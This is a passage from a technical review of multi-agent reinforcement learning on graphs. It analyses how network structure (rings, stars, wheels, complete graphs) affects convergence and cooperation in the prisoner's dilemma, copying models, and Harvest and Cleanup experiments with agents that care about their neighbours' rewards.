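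C3 depends on the graph through λ, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of links, whereas the threshold for unequal contributions in the public goods game used the lowest one. If each agent has a positive number, and replacing every agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers multiplies them all by the same factor, that factor is λ. On a ring, every agent can start with 1 and get 2, so λ = 2. In a complete graph, 1 becomes N − 1, so λ = N − 1. In a star, the leaves can start with 1 and the hub with √(N − 1), so λ = √(N − 1). In a wheel, if the rim agents start with 1 and the hub with h, a rim agent gets h + 2 and the hub gets N − 1. So λ = h + 2 and λh = N − 1, which gives λ = 1 + √N.

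| Graph | λ | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 100 | C3 in Son and colleagues' game, N = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | τ > 0.40 |
| Star | √(N − 1) | 2 | 4.36 | 9.95 | τ > 0.87 |
| Wheel | 1 + √N | 3.24 | 5.47 | 11 | τ > 1.09 |
| Complete | N − 1 | 4 | 19 | 99 | τ > 3.80 |

Adding agents to a ring doesn't raise the bound. The ring and the star have the same λ with five agents, so an experiment of that size couldn't distinguish them by λ, but with 100 agents the star's λ is five times the ring's.

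C2 is cruder because it treats the star, the wheel and the complete graph alike. Each contains an agent with N − 1 neighbours, so under C2 a single hub would look as destabilising as linking every agent to every other. C2 was the only condition in an earlier workshop paper, *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023).

### Simulations on rings, stars and complete graphs

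Hussain and colleagues first simulated three agents on a one-way ring, where each agent's reward depends only on the agent before it. At low exploration rates, the agents never settled, and their policies kept cycling close to the extremes of always or never taking a given action. At higher rates, every starting point led to the same steady policies.

They then linked 15 agents in a ring and in a complete graph. The agents played the Shapley game, which has three actions per player and is a standard example of a game in which some learning rules never converge. Agents in the complete graph needed a higher exploration rate to settle than agents in the ring.

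To see how group size matters, they looked for the lowest exploration rate at which ten different starting points all led to steady policies. As C3 predicts, this rate stayed the same on the ring as agents were added, rose in proportion to their number on the complete graph, and rose more slowly on the star. They did not simulate a wheel, but its eigenvalue suggests that it would need slightly more exploration than a star and, in a large group, far less than a complete graph.

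The game mattered as well as the graph. Agents needed much less exploration to settle down in a very nearly zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors than in the Shapley game.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the work to random networks in which each pair of agents has the same probability p of being linked. They ran 50 simulations per setting and recorded the lowest exploration rate at which all 50 settled. Denser networks needed more exploration to settle, and the difference widened as the group grew. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, more than 150 agents could settle at rates below 2 when p was 0.05, while groups of 25 could fail to settle when p was 0.75. Agents in the smaller group had more neighbours, 18 on average compared with about seven in the larger one. Sanders and colleagues (2018) had linked chaotic learning to the number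 of players, but in their games everyone played with everyone, so each new player also gave all the others another neighbour.

In these random networks, the bound on λ depends mainly on the average degree. The average degree can't be used this way for a star, because it stays below 2 however large λ becomes. Leonte and colleagues ran a test more relevant to graphs with a hub, dividing 200 agents into five communities, some more densely linked than others. The sparsely linked communities settled at lower exploration rates than the dense ones. By analogy, a star's leaves might settle with less exploration than its hub, which C1 also allows.

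The 2025 bound is twice C3. Its proof covers games in which the two agents on a link have different payoff tables, regardless of which agent has which table. In the prisoner's dilemma both agents have the same table, so the smaller bound, C3, applies.

### The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case

The question of settling has a simpler answer for the prisoner's dilemma, which is not among the simulated games. Like any two-action game in which both players have the same payoff table, it is a potential game. In such a game, a single function of everyone's choices tracks each agent's gain from changing its own. This still holds when agents play the game on every link of a graph. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) notes that Q-learners are known to reach an equilibrium in potential games, though not always a unique one. Q-learners playing the prisoner's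 dilemma therefore settle on all four graphs, at any positive exploration rate.

With Son and colleagues' payoffs, defecting earns 0.1 more per link whatever the neighbour does, so the equation for an agent with d neighbours is dz/dt = 0.1d − τz. No other agent's policy appears in this equation, so each agent moves steadily towards z = 0.1d/τ and stops there. An agent can therefore violate all three conditions and still settle, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

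They are more informative when agents want to match each other. Suppose two linked agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. A small lean towards one action in an agent's log-odds gives each neighbour a reward difference half as large in favour of that action. The lean therefore grows if τ is below λ/2 and dies out if τ is above it. With 20 agents, this threshold is 1 on the ring, 2.18 in the star, 2.74 in the wheel and 9.5 in the complete graph, each half of what C3 requires.

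At τ = 2, the 20 agents on the ring end up choosing at random and match their neighbours half the time. In the complete graph, nearly all choices end up the same, and the starting point determines which action the agents settle on. They earn twice as much per link as the agents on the ring, even though τ is far below C3's bound of 19 for the complete graph and right at its bound for the ring. A unique equilibrium makes the agents' behaviour predictable, but it can be worse for them. A group whose learning never settles can also earn more than it would at the equilibrium, according to the same 2023 paper.

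### A star where everyone has settled

Agents that settle down do not necessarily cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperate only because they explore, and exploration affects the hub and the leaves differently.

In a five-agent star with Son and colleagues' payoffs (T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3) and a rate τ of 0.4, the agents settle even though τ equals C3's bound and so doesn't satisfy it. A leaf gains 0.1 by defecting, a quarter of τ, so it defects with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.25), or about 56%. The hub gains 0.1 on each of its four links, for a total of 0.4, which equals τ, so it defects about 73% of the time.

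An agent that cooperates with probability c, and whose neighbour cooperates with probability q, earns 0.5q − 0.2 − 0.1c on their link. The hub earns about −0.01 per link and a leaf about −0.11. In 32% of their encounters, the hub defects while the leaf cooperates, and the reverse happens in only 15%. Leaves make the mistake of cooperating more often because they have less to lose from it, not because they are generous, and the hub benefits.

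The same calculation for all four graphs gives:

| Position, N = 5, τ = 0.4 | Neighbours | Defects | Average reward per link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring agent | 2 | 62% | −0.05 |
| Hub of a star | 4 | 73% | −0.01 |
| Leaf of a star | 1 | 56% | −0.11 |
| Hub of a wheel | 4 | 73% | −0.07 |
| Rim agent of a wheel | 3 | 68% | −0.08 |
| Agent in a complete graph | 4 | 73% | −0.09 |

The wheel's hub has little advantage because the rim agents have almost as much at stake as it does. In a larger wheel, the hub has more neighbours but each rim agent still has three, so the difference in stakes grows. The difference also grows in a larger star. In a 20-agent star with τ just above C3's bound of 0.87, the hub defects about 90% of the time and a leaf 53%. The hub now earns about 0.03 on each of its 19 links. A leaf earns about −0.20, roughly what it would get if everyone always defected, although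 it cooperates almost half the time.

In the five-agent star, the gap in reward per link between the hub and the leaves is largest at an intermediate exploration rate, τ. With τ = 2, the hub and leaves play almost at random, defecting 55% and 51% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. With τ = 0.15, the hub defects about 94% of the time and a leaf 66%, and the gap widens to 0.16, close to its maximum. With τ = 0.05, the hub almost always defects, while a leaf defects 88% of the time and earns −0.21, slightly less than under universal defection. As τ falls further, everyone defects and the gap disappears.

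This is awkward for one use that Hussain and colleagues propose for their theory, which is to bring play closer to a Nash equilibrium. They measure an equilibrium's distance from a Nash equilibrium by the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best action. In the five-agent star at τ = 0.4, the hub could gain 0.11 by always defecting and a leaf could gain 0.04. Their procedure repeatedly lowers the exploration rate of the agent that could gain the most, for as long as learning remains stable. It brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium in 500 random games on a ring of 15 agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is universal defection, so the procedure would remove what little cooperation there is, starting with the hub's.

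### How far does the star result reach?

The hub's advantage depends on two modelling choices. The first is that each agent sums its rewards over its links. Some models average them instead, including *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), which places the prisoner's dilemma on a network, and *Gossip Agents* (2026), which regroups its agents at random every round. With averaging, defecting is worth 0.1 to every agent, regardless of its degree. At τ = 0.4, the hub and the leaves would each defect 56% of the time and earn the same per link.

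The other choice is the Boltzmann rule, under which an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose. Son and colleagues' agents instead explore equally often however much payoff is at stake. Without memory, they would defect 97.5% of the time in every position on every graph.

The larger omission is memory. Unlike Son and colleagues' agents, these learners cannot observe an opponent's last move. They therefore cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, so none of the reasons to cooperate in a repeated game apply to them.

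Besides adding mistakes, exploration can help agents cooperate if their actions change their surroundings. Geng and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation helps to preserve a prosperous environment. A moderate amount of exploration kept agents from getting stuck in defection, as they could with less. This helped to preserve the environment, which made cooperation more valuable. If the agents also cared enough about the future, they ended up cooperating from every starting point.

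In Harvest and Cleanup, the agents' actions also change their surroundings, and the three conditions don't cover such games. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves convergence for networked games with changing states, but only for zero-sum ones, and no social dilemma is zero-sum.

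## Do agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate more when they have fewer neighbours?

The agents in this section, unlike those in the previous one, can see an opponent's last move. They often defect less when they have fewer neighbours, but the size of the effect varies between experiments, and agents with the fewest neighbours don't always defect least. The idea that sparse graphs favour cooperation comes from older models, in which agents copy successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards.

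### Agents that copy their neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied agents that either always cooperate or always defect. A cooperator pays c for each of its neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. At each step, a randomly chosen agent gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour, and it is slightly more likely to copy one with a high payoff. Copying favours cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, has a better chance of eventually converting everyone than it would if payoffs made no difference. In a large population where every agent has k neighbours, this requires

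b/c > k.

To see why, suppose an agent is about to copy one of two neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, each with k − 1 other neighbours. Strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, so cooperators tend to be next to other cooperators. When payoffs only slightly influence whom agents copy, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has. It therefore receives b more than the defector but loses ck by cooperating, so its payoff is higher only if b/c exceeds k.

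Whether copying favours cooperation depends on the copying rule. If the agent may also keep its own strategy, the threshold rises to k + 2. If a successful agent instead imposes its strategy on a random neighbour, copying never favours cooperation.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derived a formula for the exact threshold on any graph, again for payoffs with a slight influence. For the four graphs it gives:

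| Graph | Copying favours cooperation, N = 5 | Copying favours cooperation, N = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | if b/c > 6 | if b/c > 2.14 |
| Star | never | never |
| Wheel | never | if b/c > 9.5 |
| Complete | never | never |

As the group grows, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed to favour cooperation falls towards 2 on a ring and 7.7 on a wheel. On a wheel with fewer than nine agents, no ratio is high enough, according to Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*. At the ratio of 5 that Son and colleagues use, only the 32-agent ring favours cooperation.

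Even in the copying models, a low average number of neighbours is not enough for cooperation. Cooperation fails on the star, where agents have fewer than 2 neighbours on average. A leaf can copy only the hub, whatever the hub's payoff. When the hub copies, it chooses among leaves that have all received the same benefit from it, so the cooperating leaves' payoffs are always lower than the defecting leaves' by c.

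### Why learners may behave differently

In a long ring where one half defects and the other half cooperates, with b = 5 and c = 1, a defector at the boundary has one cooperating neighbour and earns 5. That neighbour earns 3, because it receives 5 from the cooperator on its other side and pays 1 to each of its two neighbours. The boundary defector's other neighbour also defects and earns nothing. If the boundary defector has to copy one of its neighbours, it will more likely copy the cooperator, which lowers its own payoff from 5 to 3. An agent that learned from its own rewards would compare the 5 from defecting with the 3 from cooperating and keep defecting.

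Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, similarly criticise copying as irrational when agents interact with only a few others. A neighbour's success depends partly on its own neighbours, whom the copier may never meet. They instead explain cooperation on networks by direct reciprocity, in which agents cooperate because others return the cooperation.

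In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Promote Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) designed a learning rule to match a copying model. Cooperation was stable in their model when agents had few neighbours, but this is weak evidence about learners that weren't designed to match a copying model. For an ordinary learner with selfish rewards, cooperating has to increase its own reward by changing what others do later.

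### Thirty-two learners on 300 random graphs

Son and colleagues tested how the graph affects such learners. Each of their 32 agents starts one game per round and trains its own neural network on both the games it starts and those its neighbours start. After 100,000 rounds, the researchers measured how many encounters in the last 100 rounds ended in mutual defection.

They generated 100 graphs of each of three types:

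- In Erdős–Rényi graphs, every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, which varied between 10% and 100% from graph to graph.
- In Barabási–Albert graphs, agents join one at a time, and each newcomer brings between one and four links. Newcomers tend to link to agents that already have many neighbours, which produces hubs.
- Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which each agent also has links to the agents two places away, so everyone has four neighbours. A share of the links, from none to all, then moves to random places. This creates shortcuts but leaves the number of links at 64.

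Denser graphs had more mutual defection. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between two agents exceeded 20%, which gives each agent about six neighbours on average. On Barabási–Albert graphs, mutual defection rose with the number of links added with each new agent. On Watts–Strogatz graphs, it rose with the share of rewired links, though less clearly.

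Mutual defection was also more common on graphs with short average paths:

| Type of graph | Mutual defection with long paths | Mutual defection with short paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős–Rényi | no figure given | above 80% in all runs but one (path below 2.5) |
| Barabási–Albert | at most 60% (path above 3) | above 80% on many graphs (path below 2.5) |
| Watts–Strogatz | below 60% (path above 3.5) | up to more than 90% (path below 3) |

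Agents that chose by coin toss would both defect in 25% of encounters. Agents that had learned always to defect would both do so in about 95% rather than 100%, because they still explore. A mutual defection level near 60% is therefore high. These figures show that sparse graphs reduce mutual defection, but not how much cooperation replaces it, because the remaining encounters include both exploitation and mutual cooperation.

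### Do more neighbours act like a lower discount factor?

Son and colleagues explain the effect of density by how long an agent keeps meeting the same strategy. An agent that sees only its opponent's last move has four possible strategies. It can always cooperate, always defect, repeat the opponent's last move or do the opposite. They call an agent that repeats the move a retaliator, and its strategy is the same as tit for tat. Against a retaliator, the discounted returns are:

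- always cooperating: R / (1 − γ)
- alternating, starting with defection: (T + γS) / (1 − γ²)
- always defecting: T + γP / (1 − γ)

With Son and colleagues' payoffs, the returns at two discount factors are:

| Discount factor γ | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.15 | −19.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At γ = 0.99, cooperating is by far the best choice. At γ = 0.2 all three returns are equal, and below that defecting is best. Son and colleagues argue that an agent with more neighbours is more likely to meet a different strategy in its next game, so it can count less on a retaliator's response. They say this has a similar effect to lowering γ.

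This is an analogy rather than a proof, but one can test it with a simpler calculation. Cooperating lowers an agent's current payoff by 0.1, whatever its opponent does. If the next opponent is a retaliator, cooperating also raises the agent's next payoff by 0.5. The agent then gains overall if 0.5γ > 0.1, or γ > c/b, which gives the threshold of 0.2.

If an agent with k neighbours has its cooperation returned only when it meets the same neighbour in its next game, which has a chance of 1/k, the condition becomes b/c > k/γ. This is nearly the same as the rule for copying. With b/c = 5 and γ = 0.99, cooperation would benefit an agent with up to four neighbours.

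But Son and colleagues' agents don't have to meet the same neighbour again. They see an opponent's last move without knowing whom it was against, so an agent that cooperates with one neighbour can get its reward from another. If a share ρ of its encounters are with retaliators and its other opponents ignore its past, cooperating pays if

0.5 × 0.99 × ρ > 0.1,

which means that ρ must exceed about 20%. This share is the same for an agent with two neighbours and one with 31. The number of neighbours affects how many retaliators the agent needs (one out of four, or seven out of 31), but a large neighbourhood doesn't by itself make cooperation unprofitable.

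The analogy also predicts a smaller effect than one might expect. If each neighbour has a 50% chance of being a retaliator, the chance that the next opponent is of the same kind as the last is 75% with two neighbours and 52% with 31. Multiplying these by 0.99 gives effective discount factors of 0.74 and 0.51, both well above 0.2.

A more basic problem is that these agents may be unable to learn that cooperation pays. A retaliator punishes an agent's defection in the agent's next game. In that game, the agent sees only its new opponent's last move, which its defection could not have affected, and has no record of its own. It therefore can't learn, through its Q-values, that the defection caused the lost reward. If its neighbours' strategies stayed fixed, the agent would end up rating defection 0.1 above cooperation in both states, even if every neighbour were a retaliator. Any lasting cooperation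 would have to come from the agents' strategies changing together, which a calculation against a fixed opponent leaves out.

Evidence from other Q-learners gives the analogy some support. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) used payoffs equivalent to b/c = 11, so cooperating with a retaliator would be the better choice at any discount factor above 0.09. Yet cooperation was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 and below. Learners can stop cooperating well above the calculated threshold, so a drop from 0.74 to 0.51 might be enough to reduce cooperation.

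### Do short paths cause defection?

The number of links can't explain the results on Watts–Strogatz graphs, because it is the same in all of them. Son and colleagues argue that a change in one agent's strategy affects its neighbours first, so defection reaches everyone sooner when paths are short. This would explain why defection spreads faster, but it doesn't so easily explain why there is more defection after 100,000 rounds on graphs that are only a few links across.

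Besides changing the path length, moving links to random places breaks up triangles, so an agent's neighbours are less likely to play each other, and it gives some agents more neighbours than others. Either of these other changes could contribute to the rise in defection.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four networks of 900 agents with an average of four neighbours each. In three of them (a square grid, a random network and a network divided into modules), every agent had exactly four neighbours. Cooperation was almost the same in these three, although the average path in the random network was less than half as long as in the grid. Cooperation stayed low throughout in the fourth, a small-world network with some long-range links.

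In Weng and Lee's measurements, only the small-world network eliminates cooperation, although they write in their abstract that random networks do. They attribute the loss to long-range links, but the random network has such links too. Differences in the number of neighbours may matter more, because the small-world network is the only one of the four in which that number can vary.

The experiment is only a weak test of the path-length explanation, because all 900 agents use a single neural network. Anything it learns from one agent's experience immediately affects all the others, so a strategy doesn't have to spread along the links.

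Weng and Lee's main result is that cooperation was fairly high when there had been little exploration during training and fell steadily as exploration increased. This happened on the grid, the random network and the modular network, with a b/c ratio of 5, as in Son and colleagues' experiment. Weng and Lee used the Boltzmann rule with an exploration rate that fell during training, then stopped the learning and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps. At high exploration, the neural network assigned nearly equal values to cooperating and defecting.

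The agents in the previous section cooperated only because they explored, but Weng and Lee's agents see their own and their neighbours' last moves, so they can learn that defecting now leads to a worse situation later. Random moves from exploration make this harder to learn. When Weng and Lee split the agents into ten groups and gave each group its own neural network, exploration reduced cooperation less, but cooperation was lower to begin with. So the effect of exploration depends partly on agents sharing a network, which Son and colleagues' agents don't do.

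### Is it best to have the fewest neighbours?

Ku and colleagues found that agents cooperated most when they had three neighbours, so having fewer did not always increase cooperation. They placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square grid and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Each agent saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round and played the same move against all of them. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only when exploring. With three, they typically cooperated for about six rounds in a row and defected for about 15. With 12, they rarely cooperated for more than a single round.

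Their explanation is that one neighbour gives an agent too little information and 12 give it too much to learn. With 12 neighbours there are 13 possible counts of cooperators, and an agent sees many of them too rarely to learn much about how to respond. A higher learning rate, which helps an agent learn from few examples, increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods and reduced it in small ones. This fits the explanation for large neighbourhoods.

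The result for one or two neighbours may also arise because agents don't always choose each other. Each agent draws its neighbours at random from the four agents next to it. The chance that a chosen neighbour has also chosen the agent is 25% when each agent has one neighbour, 75% with three and 100% with four. A neighbour that doesn't take an agent's moves into account can't reward its cooperation. The low cooperation with one neighbour therefore doesn't show how a leaf in a star would behave, because the hub always plays the leaf in return.

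Ku and colleagues also tested Barabási–Albert networks, where all links are mutual, and found the most cooperation among agents with four neighbours. Hubs hardly cooperated, but in earlier copying models on such networks they usually did, and helped to sustain cooperation among the other agents. In these networks, an agent with few neighbours is often linked to a hub, so its low cooperation may be a response to the hub's defection.

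A different kind of learner cooperates most when it has few neighbours and they stay the same. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, 100 agents on a ring compare each payoff with a fixed aspiration level. They become more likely to repeat their last move if the payoff is higher, and less likely if it is lower. Each agent plays either its two nearest neighbours or a larger, even number of nearby agents, such as six. The agents either keep their places throughout or swap places at random after every round.

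With two neighbours and b/c = 6, the agents cooperated more if they kept their places. With b/c = 2, keeping their places made almost no difference. The advantage of fixed places at b/c = 6 also shrank as the number of neighbours grew. This pattern resembles the rule b/c > k, although the agents don't copy each other.

The aspiration level helps to explain this. In the main simulations it is 1, the same as c, and payoffs are averaged over all neighbours. A cooperator therefore earns more than it aspires to only if more than 2/b of its neighbours cooperate. At b = 6 this threshold is a third, so on an ordinary ring one cooperating neighbour out of two is enough, and two adjacent cooperators can keep each other cooperating until swapping places separates them. A cooperator with six neighbours needs three of them to cooperate. At b = 2, its payoff can't exceed 1 even if all its neighbours cooperate.

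These simulations lasted at most 50 rounds and measured the benefit of keeping the same neighbours, not the effect of having fewer neighbours. In a complete graph that benefit has to be zero, because agents who swap places still face the same opponents.

### Does the graph matter much to Q-learners?

In *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2022), agents with fewer neighbours cooperated slightly more, but the difference was marginal when the temptation to defect was low. The 100 agents had no memory of past moves and averaged their rewards over their neighbours. The number of neighbours ranged from 2, an ordinary ring, to 99, a complete graph. Cooperation rates were between about a third and a half.

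Random variation is a more likely cause of this small difference than reciprocity, which can't explain it because the agents don't see one another's moves. An average over two neighbours varies more from round to round than an average over 99, so agents with fewer neighbours learn less accurate Q-values. Under the Boltzmann rule, this brings their choices closer to 50/50, which means more cooperation because these agents cooperate less than half the time.

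Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2008), in *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies*, compared Q-learners with agents that copy their most successful neighbour. On a small-world network of 225 agents with 900 links, moving 37 links completely changed how many copiers cooperated and where the cooperators were, but hardly changed the Q-learners' cooperation. The Q-learners also cooperated about as much on small-world networks as on networks with hubs, even when the temptation to defect was high.

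To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave the copiers some features of Q-learning. Copiers that considered their neighbours' total payoffs from all past rounds cooperated more, but the differences between networks grew. When these copiers also occasionally did the opposite of their selected neighbour, the differences shrank. Occasional random moves can bring cooperation back after it has died out in part of a network, which copying alone can't do.

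Wang and colleagues found similar levels of cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks whether each new node added one link or seven. This is hard to reconcile with Son and colleagues' results, which differed greatly between one link and four. The two experiments used different payoffs, group sizes and learning algorithms, and no experiment has varied these one at a time to see which explains the discrepancy. The effect of density that Son and colleagues found may therefore be specific to the kind of agent they used.

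### What would happen on the four graphs?

Son and colleagues did not set out to test the ring, star, wheel or complete graph, but the densest of their random graphs are close to complete. For agents like theirs, mutual defection in a complete graph of 32 is therefore a fairly safe prediction, as long as the opponents are assigned at random. (When agents in a complete graph choose their own partners, they can cooperate much more.)

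The ring should have the least mutual defection of the four graphs because each agent has only two neighbours and the average path length, 8.26, is almost twice the 4.39 of a Watts–Strogatz graph before any links move. This prediction extrapolates both trends beyond the graphs on which Son and colleagues measured them, and Ku and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about very small neighbourhoods.

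The two trends conflict in a star, which has few links but short paths. A star of 32 agents has 31 links, as many as a Barabási–Albert graph of the same size in which each new node adds one link. Such graphs had average path lengths that reached more than 4, and relatively little mutual defection. The star's average path length is only 1.94, and at that length mutual defection was usually above 80% on the other graphs. Comparing a star with a long-path graph that also has 31 links would show whether the number of links alone predicts the outcome.

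If the star had much more defection, the hub could be the cause rather than the short paths. The hub plays in all 32 games of every round, while a leaf plays in about one. According to the discount argument, a leaf should cooperate with a hub that retaliates, because the leaf always meets the same opponent. The hub rarely meets the same leaf twice in a row, so it should defect, and then the leaves should defect too. Ku and colleagues also found defecting hubs, which fits this explanation.

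However, each leaf sees what the hub did in its last game, even if that was against another leaf. If all the leaves retaliate, the hub is in effect playing a single tit-for-tat player and has as much reason to cooperate as it would against one. To test the effect of path length without a hub, one could rearrange the links of a Watts–Strogatz graph while keeping exactly four neighbours for every agent.

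A 32-agent wheel has 62 links, almost as many as the Watts–Strogatz graphs, but its average path length is only 1.88. If the hub defected, the rim agents could in principle keep cooperating with one another, since nearly four in five of their encounters would be with other rim agents. But retaliation makes this difficult. When a rim agent punishes the hub by defecting, its next opponent can see that its last move was a defection but not that it was against the hub. If that opponent is also a retaliator, it defects too, and the hub's defection can spread around the rim.

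## Who gains and who loses when agents care about their neighbours' rewards?

The agents in the last two sections trained only on their own rewards. Gao and Ventresca's agents also care about their neighbours' rewards, and the hub, which has the most neighbours to care about, usually ends up with the smallest reward. Their April 2026 experiment is unusual in covering all four graphs, along with three other graphs of five agents and a few larger ones.

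Each agent trained on its own game reward plus the full game reward of every neighbour. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Each run lasted 100 million steps, with 20 copies of the game running in parallel, and Gao and Ventresca repeated each combination of graph and game with five random seeds. For comparison, they also trained agents with no caring links, which earned an average of 48.3 each in Harvest and 3.0 in Cleanup.

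### What does each agent have reason to do?

When agents care about their neighbours' rewards, every agent in a complete graph and the hub of a star or wheel maximise the group's total reward. A leaf of a star counts only its own apples and the hub's.

To estimate roughly how much this changes the incentives, suppose an agent with k neighbours takes an apple that one of the other four agents, each equally likely, would otherwise have picked. It gains 1 from the apple but loses k/4 on average, because the agent that missed out is a neighbour with probability k/4. Its average net gain is 1 − k/4.

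For Cleanup, suppose the agent leaves the orchard to clean. The other four then pick the a apples it would have picked, plus g extra apples that grow because of its work, and they divide them evenly. The agent's training reward changes by (a + g)k/4 − a, so cleaning is worthwhile if

g/a > (4 − k)/k.

| Position, N = 5 | Agents whose apples count, itself included | Gain from taking an apple before another agent does | Extra apples needed for each apple given up |
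| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No caring links | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |
| Leaf of a star | 2 | 0.75 | more than 3 |
| Ring agent | 3 | 0.5 | more than 1 |
| Rim agent of a wheel | 4 | 0.25 | more than 0.33 |
| Hub, or any agent in a complete graph | 5 | 0 | any |

The calculation leaves out apples that the cleaner picks later, which is why even agents with no links do a little cleaning.

In a star, the hub has by far the most reason to clean and the least reason to compete for apples. In a wheel of five, the rim agents are almost as willing to clean as the hub, but in a larger wheel they would be much less willing than the hub. With 32 agents, a rim agent would need more than 9 extra apples for each one it gave up, and a leaf of a star would need more than 30, while a hub would still need hardly any. In a complete graph, all the agents are equally willing to clean, so the incentives don't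 determine who does it.

Agents that care about their neighbours' rewards also lose more when they fine a neighbour. A hit takes 1 from the shooter and 50 from the target, so the shooter's training reward falls by 51 if the target is a neighbour and by 1 if not. A leaf therefore loses 51 by hitting the hub but only 1 by hitting another leaf, while the hub loses 51 whichever agent it hits.

If these agents played Son and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, the dilemma would disappear on all four graphs, whatever an agent's position. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 5, and an agent that cares about its partner values that 5 as if it were its own. Position matters in Harvest and Cleanup because an agent's actions affect everyone in the game, while its training reward includes only its own and its neighbours' rewards.

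Whether agents care about the same agents they affect also matters in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, where agents agree in advance to hand over a fixed part of their rewards. In one of its games, played on a one-way ring with the paper's basic payoffs, an agent that defects gains 1, the agent before it loses 3, and nobody else is affected. If each agent gives a quarter of its reward to the agent whose choice affects it, nobody gains by defecting, however long the ring is. If each agent has to share equally with all the others, most of what it gives goes to agents whose choices don't affect it. Removing the gain from defecting then requires agents to keep at most 43% of their own reward in a group of five, and at most 9% in a group of 32. Harvest and Cleanup on a star have the reverse problem, since a leaf affects four agents but cares about only one.

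### How much of the reward did the hub get?

Gao and Ventresca summarise each group with their bridging capacity index, the reward-weighted average of the agents' bridging scores. An agent's score is 1 minus Burt's constraint, which is high when the agent's neighbours are also linked to one another. The constraint is the sum of one squared number per neighbour. That number is the share of the agent's links that go directly to the neighbour plus the share that reaches it through a third agent.

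The hub of a five-agent star has a quarter of its links with each leaf and no indirect routes to any of them, so its constraint is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25 and its score is 0.75. The hub of a five-agent wheel has the same share of links with each rim agent, but it can also reach each one through that agent's two rim neighbours, which adds 2 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/6. Its constraint is therefore 4 × (5/12)² = 0.694 and its score is 0.306, slightly less than a rim agent's 0.344.

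The index gives the hub's share s of the group's reward. In the star, where leaves score 0, the index is 0.75s. In the wheel, it is 0.344 − 0.0386s. An equal share would be 20%.

| Graph | Index if all earn the same | Median index, Harvest | Hub's share, Harvest | Median index, Cleanup | Hub's share, Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 0.150 | 0.023 | 3% | 0 | 0% |
| Wheel | 0.336 | 0.339 | 13% | 0.343 | 3% |
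| Ring | 0.500 | 0.500 | no hub | 0.500 | no hub |
| Complete | 0.234 | 0.234 | no hub | 0.234 | no hub |

In the star graph, the 95% confidence interval for the index in Harvest corresponds to a hub share between 2% and 4.6%. In Cleanup, the hub got almost nothing in every run.

The wheel's figures are much less precise because the hub and the rim agents have similar scores. A change of 0.001 in the index, the smallest that Gao and Ventresca report for the wheel, changes the hub's share by 2.6 percentage points. In the middle half of the runs, the hub's share ranged from about 11% to 16% in Harvest and from about 0% to 11% in Cleanup, all below an equal share.

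In their appendix, Gao and Ventresca interpret the wheel's index the other way, concluding from its near-maximum value that the agents who bridge gaps between others collect much of the reward. The hub would be such an agent in a star, but in the five-agent wheel the rim agents have the higher bridging score, so an index near the maximum means that the hub receives little of the reward.

The index can't show inequality on the ring or in the complete graph. Gao and Ventresca describe individual rewards in the complete graph, where the order of the agents was random. They report little about individual agents on the ring, where rewards within a single run could have been very unequal.

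Two of the other graphs help to show that the hub's low reward isn't unique to the star. In one, two agents are each linked to the same three others but not to each other. These two were the poorest in all five runs. By the same conversion of the index, they received about 15% of the reward between them in Harvest and less than 1% in Cleanup, compared with 40% under equal shares. In the house graph, a square with a triangle on top, two agents have three neighbours and the rest have two. One of the two best-connected agents was always the poorest, but which one varied between runs.

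The five-agent wheel was the exception. Its hub earned the least in three of five runs and ranked second-lowest or in the middle in the other two. These runs were probably in Harvest, since Gao and Ventresca write that in Cleanup an agent with the highest degree always earned the least, and the hub is the only such agent in the wheel. They attribute the exception to the overlap in whom the agents care about. A rim agent cares about three of the four others, so the wheel behaves much like a complete graph. In a large wheel the overlap would be far smaller and the hub would probably do worse, but Gao and Ventresca didn't test one.

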